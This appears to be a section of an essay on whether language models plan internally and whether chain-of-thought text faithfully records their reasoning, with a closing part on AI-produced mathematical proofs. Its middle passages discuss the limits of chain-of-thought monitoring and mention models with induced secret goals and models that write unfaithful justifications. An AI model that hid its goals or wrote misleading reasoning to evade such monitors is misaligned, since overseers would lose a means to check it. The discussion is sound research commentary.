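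### When a model can write things down

These experiments study planning that never appears in the text. Many current models also write a long passage, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This means they don't have one of Leela's main limitations, its fixed 15 layers per move. If a language model with 60 layers writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it runs through 60,000 layers in that time, and it can write more when the problem is harder.

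In 2024 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to planning inside a model, but they reply that a model could still do simpler planning by rules of thumb, as people do when they plan what to say. A chain of thought weakens the argument further, because the model can spend more time on an answer by producing more tokens.

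The extra computation is limited because the last layers of one pass can affect the first layers of the next only through the token the model has just written. Anything the model works out late in a pass therefore has to go into the text before its early layers can use it. This makes the text part of the computation, but the model may not use the text in a way that matches what it means to us.

### Is the text a record of thinking?

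Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling such text a "reasoning trace" or "thinking trace". They accept that it improves performance but deny that a reader can see from it how the model reached its answer.

Part of their argument is that the training of DeepSeek's model R1 didn't check whether its intermediate steps were valid. R1 learned by writing intermediate text and an answer to many problems. A program checked the answers, and training made the passages that had ended in correct ones more likely. The text's resemblance to a person's notes isn't much evidence that the steps are valid either, because DeepSeek influenced how the text reads. An earlier version, R1-Zero, tended to mix English and Chinese, and DeepSeek used additional data and filtering to reduce this.

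DeepSeek drew attention to a moment when its model wrote "aha" partway through a problem. People usually say "aha" when they have just realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no internal state of that kind, and that its next pass differs from the one before only because the text is one token longer.

This conclusion seems premature. One token can change everything that comes after it. For instance, a model that has written "wait" may go on to check a step it would otherwise have accepted. Researchers could also test whether something changed inside the model before it wrote "aha", just as the Anthropic team found "rabbit" in Claude's activations several words before it appeared in the text.

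*Beyond Semantics* (2025) extends the objection to the safety practice of monitoring models by reading their intermediate text. It argues that this text can improve performance without making sense to a reader, and that such monitoring is unwise until there is better evidence that the text corresponds to the models' internal computation.

One reply is that people have caught models pursuing secret goals by reading their chains of thought, in research that Hanna and Ameisen mention where the goals had been deliberately induced. The text can be worth monitoring even if it is incomplete or unreliable, as long as nobody takes a harmless-looking passage as proof that nothing is wrong.

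Another reply is that a chain of thought could be part of the reasoning without being a record of it. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. We could change the 68 to 78 and let it continue. If it now answers 418, it is calculating with the written number, as the text suggests. If it still answers 408, it either corrected the error or got the answer some other way. This test is like inserting a plan into the Sokoban agent, but easier because we can read the text directly. Kambhampati and colleagues leave room for such work by exempting research into how the text helps the model. They also report that studies checking whether such text leads logically to the solution have found it lacking.

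(They set aside explanations that a model gives afterwards, which can be plainly wrong. When the Anthropic team asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Inside, they had found it estimating the total and working out the last digit in parallel.)

When researchers nudge a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes a chain of thought that justifies that answer. Kambhampati and colleagues could fairly cite this as a reason not to trust the chain of thought. Maar and colleagues see hidden planning in it, because the model must have had the answer in some form before it wrote the steps leading to it, just as Claude had "rabbit" before it wrote "like a starving". So an unfaithful chain of thought can be evidence that the model looks ahead.

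### Mathematics without a mechanism

By late 2026, there was much stronger evidence that AI systems reason than anything from games. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems solved dozens of open mathematical problems in a few months, some of them with human help. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of these problems.

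*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, and that 42% of them came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a system might find by trying a great many cases. Nobody had solved these problems before, so no system could have looked up the solutions. A proof is also a sequence of steps that support a conclusion, whatever went on inside the system that produced it.

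Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also uses the phrase "existence proof", for the fact that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Those contributions show ability, but a finished proof does not show whether the system planned it or tried hundreds of approaches and kept the one that worked. OpenAI published summaries of its model's attempts for only ten of the results, and Leech and colleagues object that even these are not "reasoning traces", as OpenAI calls them.

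One can therefore argue that current AI systems reason without citing Leela. Game networks are more useful for studying how a trained network can use predictions about the future to choose its current action. Researchers have traced much of that process in the Sokoban agent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater achievement than a solved box puzzle, but it doesn't show in comparable detail how the system found it.
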